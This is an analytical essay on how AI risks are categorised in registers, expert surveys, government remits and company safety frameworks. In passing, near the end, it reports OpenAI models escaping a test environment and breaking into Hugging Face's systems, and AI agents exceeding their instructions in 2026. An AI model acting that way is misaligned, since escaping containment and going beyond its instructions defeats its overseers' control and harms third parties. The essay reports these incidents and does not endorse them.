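| Data leak | Data leak 11.5%: action | Stolen password 4%, bug 4%, supplier 4%: no action |

Although the danger to customers is the same in both companies, the one that sorts by harm will deal with the leak and ignore the update, while the one that sorts by cause will do the opposite.

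Lowering the threshold to 3% would catch most of these rows, but a more detailed register could split them into rows below 3%. A threshold based on money would have the same problem. If each of the update's three harms would cost £1 million, the total expected loss is £100,000 a year under either sorting. But a rule that ignored rows with an expected loss below £60,000 would ignore all three harms if they were listed in separate rows.

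Scores can have the same effect as percentages. In the UK Government's toolkit, a chance below 5% scores 1 for likelihood and a chance from 5% to 20% scores 2. If a leak has an impact score of 4, each of the three causes scores 4 in total and the combined row scores 8. The council that accepts anything up to 6 would accept each cause listed separately but act on the combined row.

The toolkit partly solves this by letting the team give a risk with several possible outcomes a single impact score, either by weighting the outcomes or by using the highest. That keeps the faulty update in one row, but it would not help with the leak, where somebody has to notice that three rows lead to the same harm.

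The 11.5% figure is also right only if the causes are independent. If an overworked security team is behind all three, they may often occur in the same years, and the chance of at least one leak could be as low as 4%. If no two happened in the same year, the chance would be 12%. Someone who combines the rows therefore has to find out what the causes have in common, which may be the most useful thing to know about them.

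### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows both causes and harms, so there is no need to choose between them. Safety engineers in industries such as oil and aviation draw one for each serious event they want to prevent. The event goes in the middle, and lines fan out to its causes on the left and the harms that could follow on the right. Controls placed on the left-hand lines make the event less likely, and those on the right-hand lines limit the damage if it happens.

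The leak would look like this, read from left to right:

| Cause | Control before the event | Event | Control after the event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password, 4% | Second check at login | Customers' data leaks, 11.5% | Quick warnings to customers and banks | Fraud |
| Software bug, 4% | Code review | | Help for customers who need a new address or phone number | Harassment |
| Careless supplier, 4% | Audit of the supplier | | Prompt report to the regulator | Fines |

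The company applies its 6% rule to the leak in the middle of the diagram, so it has to act. It can then use the causes on the left to decide what to buy. Eliminating one cause would reduce the chance of a leak only to 7.8%, which is still too high. Halving the risk from each of the three would reduce it to 5.9%, just below the threshold, and might cost less. A company that listed the causes as separate rows at 4% would not have made this comparison, because each row would be below the threshold.

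The controls on the right don't change the 11.5%, but they may reduce the impact score. They also work when the cause is one that nobody has thought of.

For the faulty update, the diagram has one line on the left and three on the right, one for each harm. The event in the middle is labelled 10%, and the harms are labelled 5%, 3% and 2%. The head of engineering could own the event while the billing manager prepares for wrong bills, and neither would need a separate risk score.

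Somebody still has to choose the event in the middle. A billing manager might reasonably choose "customers get wrong bills" and list the faulty update as one of several causes. An engineer might choose the update itself. The two diagrams would overlap, and the company could count the same update twice. A large organisation might also need hundreds of diagrams.

For most organisations, an ordinary register with one row per event is probably good enough if they add a column for causes and another for harms, and check the totals for each cause and each harm before they apply a threshold. Hospitals do something similar when they code an injury and its external cause separately.

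Sometimes the total has to cover more than one organisation. If ten government departments use the same supplier's model, each may record a small risk from a faulty update and accept it. The toolkit encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams, partly to show where mapping causes and designing treatments would be most worthwhile.

Bow-tie diagrams work less well for gradual harm. If benefits staff slowly lose the ability to judge a claim without AI, there may be no single event to put in the middle.

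### The UK's national register

The British government keeps gradual risks apart from sudden ones. Its main public list, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and is the external version of a national security assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks in it, including eight linked scenarios. Each entry describes the worst plausible version of an emergency, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Assessors score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, basing the impact score on the most severe consequences in seven areas, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy.

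The register separates risks by cause, into malicious ones, such as terrorism, and non-malicious ones, such as floods. This affects the scores because assessors estimate the chance of a malicious risk over two years and a non-malicious one over five. They use the shorter period for malicious risks because those threats can change much faster.

The different periods make sense for planning, but they make likelihood scores hard to compare. A 4% chance over two years is about 2% a year, while a 4% chance over five years is about 0.8% a year. Both score 3, which covers chances from 1% to 5%.

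Sorting by cause can also split one harm across two rows. The 2026 edition has a new risk for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, alongside an existing one for accidental failure, though either could leave a family without water. It also has separate new risks for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and for other disruption to it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cyber attack on data infrastructure has a 4% chance over two years and the other disruption has a 4% chance over five, so each scores 3. If the two are independent and the rates stay steady, the chance that at least one happens within five years is about 13%, which would score 4.

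Having two rows makes sense because preventing an attack on a water company requires intelligence about hostile states and criminals, while preventing an accident requires engineers who replace old pipes. The government also deals with part of the problem in its response plans. According to the guide, the UK prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, "regardless of their cause". It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that can help in almost any emergency. In effect, the register covers much of the left side of a bow tie diagram, which shows causes, and the response plans cover the right side, which shows consequences.

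The other main division is between acute and chronic risks. Acute risks, such as a major fire, are events with a beginning and an end that need an emergency response. Chronic risks gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government assesses chronic risks separately, using a different method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* lists 26 of them under seven themes, with AI under technology and cybersecurity.

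AI also affects the acute risks. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. Whenever the government updates the register, the official responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks such as AI interact with that risk and make it worse.

Treating AI as a cause that affects many rows is reasonable, since a hospital that has lost its computers needs the same help whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. However, the scores may not show how much AI has changed the risk. The band for a likelihood of 4 runs from 5% to 25%, so AI could raise the chance of an emergency from 6% to 24% without changing its score. This could happen to several risks at once.

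The label "chronic" also fits some of AI's dangers better than others. The slow loss of jobs is chronic, but a model that escaped its developer's control and attacked the power grid would cause an acute emergency. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister did not promise that it would. The minister said that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has an AI risk register that includes loss of control. The additions the guide describes for 2026 include threats to democracy and a failure of digital resilience, but not loss of control.

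However, DSIT does not own every AI risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, another ministerial answer, Narayan (2026) explains that four other departments manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that DSIT does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas other departments own. Assigning risks by type of harm puts weapons experts in charge of weapons risks, but one model may have dangerous abilities in both biology and hacking. A control on the model, such as better protection against theft, could reduce both risks, so the departments would need to agree on who should ask for it and who should pay.

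### What 272 experts feared most

Registers need likelihoods, but there is little past data for many AI risks, so one alternative is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi survey for which a team from MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. In a Delphi survey, people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

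The rows came from the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' repository. For each risk within their own expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

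The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These thresholds are very uneven. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the losses would count as catastrophic even if society did well overall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

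Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | What the heading describes | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A hazard | 21.5% | 12% |
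| Competitive dynamics | A cause | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | A harm, and the misuse that leads to it | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A harm | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | A harm that an AI system causes inadvertently | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order means little, because the average severities ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk and who was vulnerable to it. Responsibility included an actor's "causal influence" on the harm as well as its obligation and ability to act. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as regulators, as most responsible, and users and the public as most vulnerable. A hospital that sorts its register by harm will probably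 list the dangers to its patients quite well, but for many of those dangers it will name as owner a hospital manager who has no power over how the developer trains its model.

### Why the percentages don't add up

In this survey, competitive dynamics means that developers or states race each other and are more likely to release unsafe systems. A race ends in catastrophe only if an unsafe system does something terrible or helps somebody else do it. Suppose a company hurries to release a model that can design viruses, and terrorists use it to kill two million people. An expert could reasonably count those deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

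The experts' comments suggest that some counted this way. One cited deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine to justify a rating for dangerous capabilities, though the weapons row explicitly includes autonomous weapons. Another cited the cost of scams in Australia when rating false information, though fraud has its own row. A third put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% and called it a direct cause of other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment.

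The percentages therefore cannot be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding up all 18 risks with a chance of at least 10% would give 180% or more, which is impossible. The five in the table add up to 90% under business as usual, but the chance would be that high only if no two ever happened together. It would be 21.5% if the other four happened only when dangerous capabilities also led to catastrophe, and the survey cannot narrow this range.

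Saeri and colleagues warn against this mistake. They did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also agree that the dangerous capabilities and weapons categories overlap in practice, and that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. To separate the two, they put a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident.

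In their supplement, however, the team describes the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive and says that the experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. The warning about overlap seems more accurate, given what the experts wrote. Elsewhere the team accepts that some risks interact and that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on them.

Despite the overlap, a government could use the survey to see which subjects worry experts most. It should not divide a safety budget in proportion to the percentages, because that would pay several times for the same imagined disaster. It also should not add up the benefits of mitigation across rows. Pragmatic mitigations lower the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points, and some of the reductions in other rows may be the same improvement.

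The count of 18 risks also depends on how broadly each heading is drawn. The heading for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing an ordinary AI tool. If its 21% came equally from cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, with no overlap, splitting it into three rows would put each at 7%, below the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues kept the broad headings because more rows would have made the survey too long. They also describe the 10% line as a reference point, not an objective threshold.

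The overlap does not undermine their argument that many official rules on risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. A single row at 21% is enough to support it, if the estimate is roughly right.

The experts' probability estimates may be unreliable. The experts knew about AI risks but had no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Each expert rated only familiar subjects, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The margins are also wide, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. That interval covers only the variation among the experts who answered.

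The survey's figures also cannot show how much risk AI adds, because the survey has no matching estimates for a world without AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. An expert in the survey similarly asked whether to compare the harm from unequal performance with a world without AI. For example, a flawed medical model may lead to deaths, but the realistic alternative might be an expensive test that many of the same patients would never get.

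### Who acts, and when

Someone who owns a risk in the register and has a budget for it still has to choose a control. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page describes a database of 2,206 possible measures from 47 published frameworks. The team classified each measure by its aim and by how it brings about change. They also recorded who carries it out, the risk it addresses, the stage of the AI system's life, and the step of risk management.

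The first version was much smaller, with 831 measures from 13 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes attempts to group them by actor, by stage and by the risk they address, among other ways. Many of the measures did not name a risk. "Audit the system" might be good advice, but an audit for misinformation risks needs to be different from one for weapons risks.

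Recording the actor and stage separately makes it easier to turn a general recommendation into a task. The faulty update in the earlier example might lead to these entries, which are illustrations and not rows from the database:

| Control | Actor | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the update on billing and login tasks | Model's developer | Before release | Makes a faulty update less likely |
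| Give it to 1% of customers first | Company running the chatbot | During release | Limits how many people any fault can reach |
| Keep the old version ready to restore | Company running the chatbot | After release | Shortens all three harms |
| Check unusual bills before sending them | Billing department | After release | Reduces wrong bills only |

The first control needs a clause in the developer's contract, while the others need the company's own staff and money. If the company recorded only the type of harm, the billing department might buy the last control and leave customers exposed to lockouts and insults. Recording only the cause might lead the company to pay for more testing and overlook a cheap check that would catch wrong bills whatever their cause.

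The database lists suggested measures, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that it does not show which ones organisations use or how well they work, so a measure that appears in many frameworks may still be ineffective. A language model helped to classify the entries, and the team checked its classifications against those of human reviewers. This check was important because the AI assistants used for the first version had missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented them.

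The Delphi survey cannot supply the missing evidence on how well controls work. Its description of "pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately brief, so the experts may have imagined different policies when they lowered their estimates. To judge whether the first control would cut the chance of a faulty update from 10% to 5%, or only to 9%, an owner would have to look at what similar tests had caught before.

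## Does the choice of categories change what gets governed?

In a company's risk register, merging two rows can push a risk over the threshold for action, so the headings clearly affect what the company does. It is harder to tell whether the same happens with governments and AI developers, because the people who choose the categories often write the rules as well. There are three possibilities, and more than one could be true:

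- Categories shape rules. People who work from a list without job losses write rules that ignore job losses.
- Rules shape categories. A law requires companies to assess manipulation, so they add a heading for it.
- Politics and capacity shape both. A government that worries about national security, and employs people who can test for weapons risks, puts weapons on its list and in its rules for the same reason.

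If categories shape rules, the list of risk categories should change first and the rules should follow, even where nobody's priorities have changed. If rules shape categories, new headings should appear in the list after a new law. If politics or capacity shapes both, the list and the rules should change at about the same time.

### What 1,000 documents cover

The largest study of which AI risks get governed comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown's research group CSET. It uses AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. In April 2026, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an expanded map with more than 1,000.

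The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. A document got 1 if it never mentioned the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it explicitly described measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, risks from several systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentrated power and environmental harm.

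Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published counts for the American federal part of the collection. They took 684 documents with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. This is a selection of their results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
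| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

"Governance failure" is missing from this selection because the model misapplied the term. A document should count only if it explains how governance might fail, so a bill that only sets up an oversight board should score 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model's interpretation of the term is "not correct enough" to support the ranking. Hung and colleagues nevertheless list 267 documents that mention governance failure, 107 of them in detail, and it would be unwise to rely on either number.

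The team also found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language. This casts some doubt on the high counts but much less on the low ones. If the model overcounts, the true number of documents that deal with multi-agent risks is probably nine or fewer. The test used six documents, too few to establish how large the errors are, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* says that a systematic validation study is still under way.

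Most of the full collection also comes from the United States, and most of that from the federal government, so the map is a poor guide to Europe or China. It includes proposals as well as laws, and counts every document equally. A flood-forecasting act's section on research fellowships, which discusses AI as a possible research topic, counts as much as an executive order on AI.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

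The counts in the table don't show that lawmakers neglected environmental harm because their taxonomies left it out, partly because AGORA generally excludes laws that apply to everybody. These include the permit and pollution rules that a data centre must follow whether or not it runs AI.

Finance shows how misleading the omission could be. Experts in the Delphi survey gave the finance and insurance sector the highest possible vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud. Yet Hung and colleagues found that only 20% of the federal documents covering fraud mentioned the sector. Banks must already follow many rules about fraud, few of which mention AI. Hung and colleagues say their figures do not prove that regulation has failed, though they think AI could bring risks to finance and healthcare that the general rules don't fully address.

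Another problem is that Slattery and colleagues first published their taxonomy in 2024, while some of the documents are from 2020. The taxonomy cannot have caused the people who drafted the earlier documents to leave something out. They may have used some other list, or none, and the scores do not record which.

Putting a risk on a prominent list is clearly not enough to get it governed, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim that categories change what gets governed. DeepMind's six areas have included environmental and economic harms since 2021, and the federal government's profile for generative AI has covered environmental impacts since 2024. But only two of the 684 federal documents cover environmental harm in detail, and none covers the devaluation of human effort.

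The MIT team suggests that some topics have had longer to mature in policy debates, already have technical and legal frameworks, or fit established regulatory concepts. The third explanation is about categories, but those already in law. A legislator who wants to protect privacy can borrow definitions, penalties and perhaps a regulator from existing law. Nobody has comparable tools for dealing with two companies' AI agents that collude without being instructed to.

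Showing that a taxonomy caused a gap would take a different kind of evidence, such as drafts showing that officials dropped a risk when they adopted a standard list. It would also help to find two similar agencies that started from different lists and ended up with different rules.

### Franklin's 609 scores

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), Covi Franklin scored 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act, voluntary frameworks and company policies, on 29 kinds of risk. An instrument scored 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64.

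A low average is compatible with good governance, because a single law need not address every risk. A hacking law, for example, need not deal with unemployment. Suppose each of the 29 risks were covered by enforceable rules in one instrument and ignored by the other 20. Every risk would be covered by enforceable law, yet the average would be 87 divided by 609, or about 0.14.

The best score that each risk gets from any instrument would be more useful. Franklin partly provides this by reporting that 11 of the 29 risks get almost no coverage from any instrument. But some of the 11 are missing remedies rather than risks. One is "macroprudential AI regulation", which would mean supervising AI's effects on the whole economy much as central banks supervise the financial system. A category named after a remedy that hardly anyone has tried is bound to score close to zero, so in this respect Franklin's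 categories do affect the result.

Alignment and control had the highest average of the eight broad areas (1.04), and economic and systemic risks had the lowest (0.30). Franklin concludes that governance "follows institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". An AI company that writes a safety policy already knows how to test a model and publish the results. Dealing with job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together, and Franklin thinks the institutions to coordinate them on AI do not yet exist.

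This explanation is plausible, and the two studies both found little on economic harm despite using different lists of risks. But Franklin did not measure institutional capability separately, so the explanation rests on the same scores it is meant to explain. It also fits environmental harm poorly, because governments have had environmental agencies with inspectors and instruments for decades, yet the federal AI documents hardly mention the subject. Those agencies may already be dealing with data centres under general law, in which case the low count does not reflect a gap in governance.

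Franklin selected the instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, so they were likely to contain more about control of advanced models than about wages.

Companies' interests may also affect which risks their policies cover. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's scored 0.3 and DeepMind's 0. Franklin argues that companies address risks that could keep their products from succeeding and leave out risks they contribute to, such as market concentration. This explanation fits the company scores at least as well as one based on capability, since a large AI company could easily hire economists to study concentration.

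### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

The British government changed the scope of its AI testing body on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When the institute launched in November 2023, its remit included social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as loss of human control over AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure.

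The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

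Kyle gave two main reasons. The new name would match what the public expected of such a body, and the institute's staff were the wrong people to judge bias. He argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute employs scientists, while deciding what counts as bias or discrimination is a job for politicians.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the department was handling bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to tackle discrimination by AI systems, and through work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and responsible to use). The letter describes a new team for crime but none for bias.

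Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the AI Security Institute would no longer focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new label mostly described what the staff were already doing. But even if the institute had done little on bias under its old remit, it could have done more later, and the government removed that option.

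The risks that remain in the government's new remit are all connected with crime, national security or disaster. The distinction between type and cause does not explain this selection. The remit includes fraud, which people commit deliberately, and loss of control, which might happen without anyone intending it, but it leaves out discrimination, whether intended or not. Either sort of taxonomy can include a biased hiring system, so neither would have forced the government to drop discrimination.

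The timing also suggests a political decision. Kyle announced the name, the remit and the new team together, in a speech that presented security as a condition for economic growth. Fortune (2025) compared the speech's tone with the Trump administration's calls that week for a less risk-averse approach to AI. A change of priorities seems to have produced both the new category and the new programme of work.

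The old meaning of "safety" survives elsewhere in the British state. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a parliamentary briefing from October 2026, still lists biased training data among the risks, giving the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic patients. It describes the institute's main role as testing new models before and after release. After several AI agents exceeded their instructions in the summer of 2026, the government also announced a team to respond to such incidents. Events had added to the agenda within 18 months, although the institute kept its name.

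### Persuasion leaves one list and joins others

AI developers have lists of their own. Many publish safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities that a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The first version, which OpenAI released as a beta in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and a model's ability to act by itself. What happened next is easiest to follow in order:

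| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from the categories it tracks |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice makes harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for legal requirements, which covers harmful manipulation |

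OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the April change. The company now tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for this list:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the danger.
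- Severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could have achieved the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. Measurability seems unlikely to be the problem, because OpenAI had previously rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion. The last two criteria are more likely, since propaganda existed long before 2021 and usually works slowly.

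The same two criteria would exclude many other harms, such as discrimination by employers, because it existed before AI, and loss of skills, because it happens gradually. A list based on these criteria will mostly contain sudden disasters, however many other risks were considered. The criteria are reasonable for deciding when to hold back a model, because a company cannot apply a threshold to something it cannot measure. But OpenAI also has a second list, for capabilities that need more research before it can track them, and it did not put persuasion there either.

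OpenAI no longer has a capability threshold for persuasion that could delay a release. It now governs persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These mostly address how the product behaves and what customers do with it.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a category for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to cause severe harm. The company said the category built on its own research into manipulation. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* outlines the framework's process, which runs from early-warning tests through mitigation to a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products and can both test for persuasion, so neither commercial interest nor technical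 capacity easily explains why they chose differently. The criteria each company wrote for its own list probably made a difference.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets requirements such as California's law and the EU's Code. The framework covers all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation. This is good evidence that rules can shape categories, because OpenAI had dropped a closely related risk under its own criteria and then covered manipulation in a document written for regulators. DeepMind's addition also came soon after the Code, but the timing is weaker evidence there because the company had done its own research.

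### What a heading sets in motion

Including a category on its list can be expensive for a company. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, was close to the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The company's new monitoring used about 20% extra computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level and that it needed stronger safeguards. The model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

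If Astra had instead been extraordinarily good at changing voters' minds, it would not have crossed any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI might still have responded, perhaps through the framework it wrote for regulators. But for cybersecurity, OpenAI had a definition, a test and a required response ready before the model existed. In this case the category came before the safeguards, as we would expect if categories shape rules.

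Putting a risk in a category does not guarantee a response to it, however. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the framework requires. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the chief executive co-led that committee at the time. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requests evaluations but does not require them.

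They also compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with Slattery and colleagues' 24 subdomains and found that it gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them, though three of the 21 get some research instead. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI presents the framework as one part of its safety work and says that other parts deal with less severe harms. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Still, the framework covers little of the field, which readers could miss if they take its name to mean a plan for AI risks in general.

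The list may soon change again. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version.

### Whose harms count

Some scholars think the search for a neutral list is a mistake. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, argues that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. One of its cases is a classification of nursing tasks, which nursing researchers drew up so that hospitals would recognise work missing from their records, such as comforting a patient. But once the work had a code, managers could also monitor it more closely.

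In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar argument about AI. They say taxonomies "are not neutral", because institutions with incentives build them for particular purposes. A list centred on AI systems directs attention to technical safeguards, while a causal list may help people find other places to intervene. When risk seems to be a property of the model, managing it seems like a job for the developer's engineers, and questions about rights and compensation are left out of the discussion.

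The Hugging Face breach is one of their examples. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the breach, but treated governance as outside its scope. The example shows that a description can hide the part people played in an incident. It does not show that a different taxonomy would have led to different rules, and Domino and Weedon's point about incentives suggests that the same institutions might have ignored one.

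Researchers supply many of the categories, and they are divided too. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that people already suffer, while the safety papers dealt more with dangers from future capabilities. According to a language model's ratings, 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field.

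An official who consults only one of these fields will get a very different list of risks from one who consults only the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the divide affects which risks governments prioritise, but their data cover research papers, not government decisions. They also found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance. Transparency is among the most covered risks in the MIT map, perhaps partly because officials hear about it from both fields.

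The opposing view is that an institution has to leave things out to do anything well. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon requires biologists, secure facilities and the trust of intelligence agencies. An institute that also had to study wages, bias and energy use on the same budget would know less about each. It might also lose the cooperation of companies or ministers whenever it published a finding on a politically divisive subject. The British institute's detailed investigation of its own July 2026 test suggests that its specialists can do difficult work on misbehaving models, though nobody knows how a broader institute would have performed.

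Kyle's version of the argument relies on a cleaner division between science and politics than exists. A scientist can measure whether a diagnostic tool misses more cancers in one ethnic group without deciding how large a difference is acceptable. The decision to count fraud, but not discrimination, among the most serious risks was also a political judgement. It may have been a good one, but scientists could not have made it by measurement alone.

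A narrow remit is much easier to defend if another body with comparable staff and access takes over the rest. Kyle's letter mentions no programme to test new models for bias the way the institute tests them for security risks. A medical regulator may check a diagnostic tool before hospitals use it, but no British body has an equally obvious duty to check whether a general chatbot gives worse health advice to some ethnic groups than to others.
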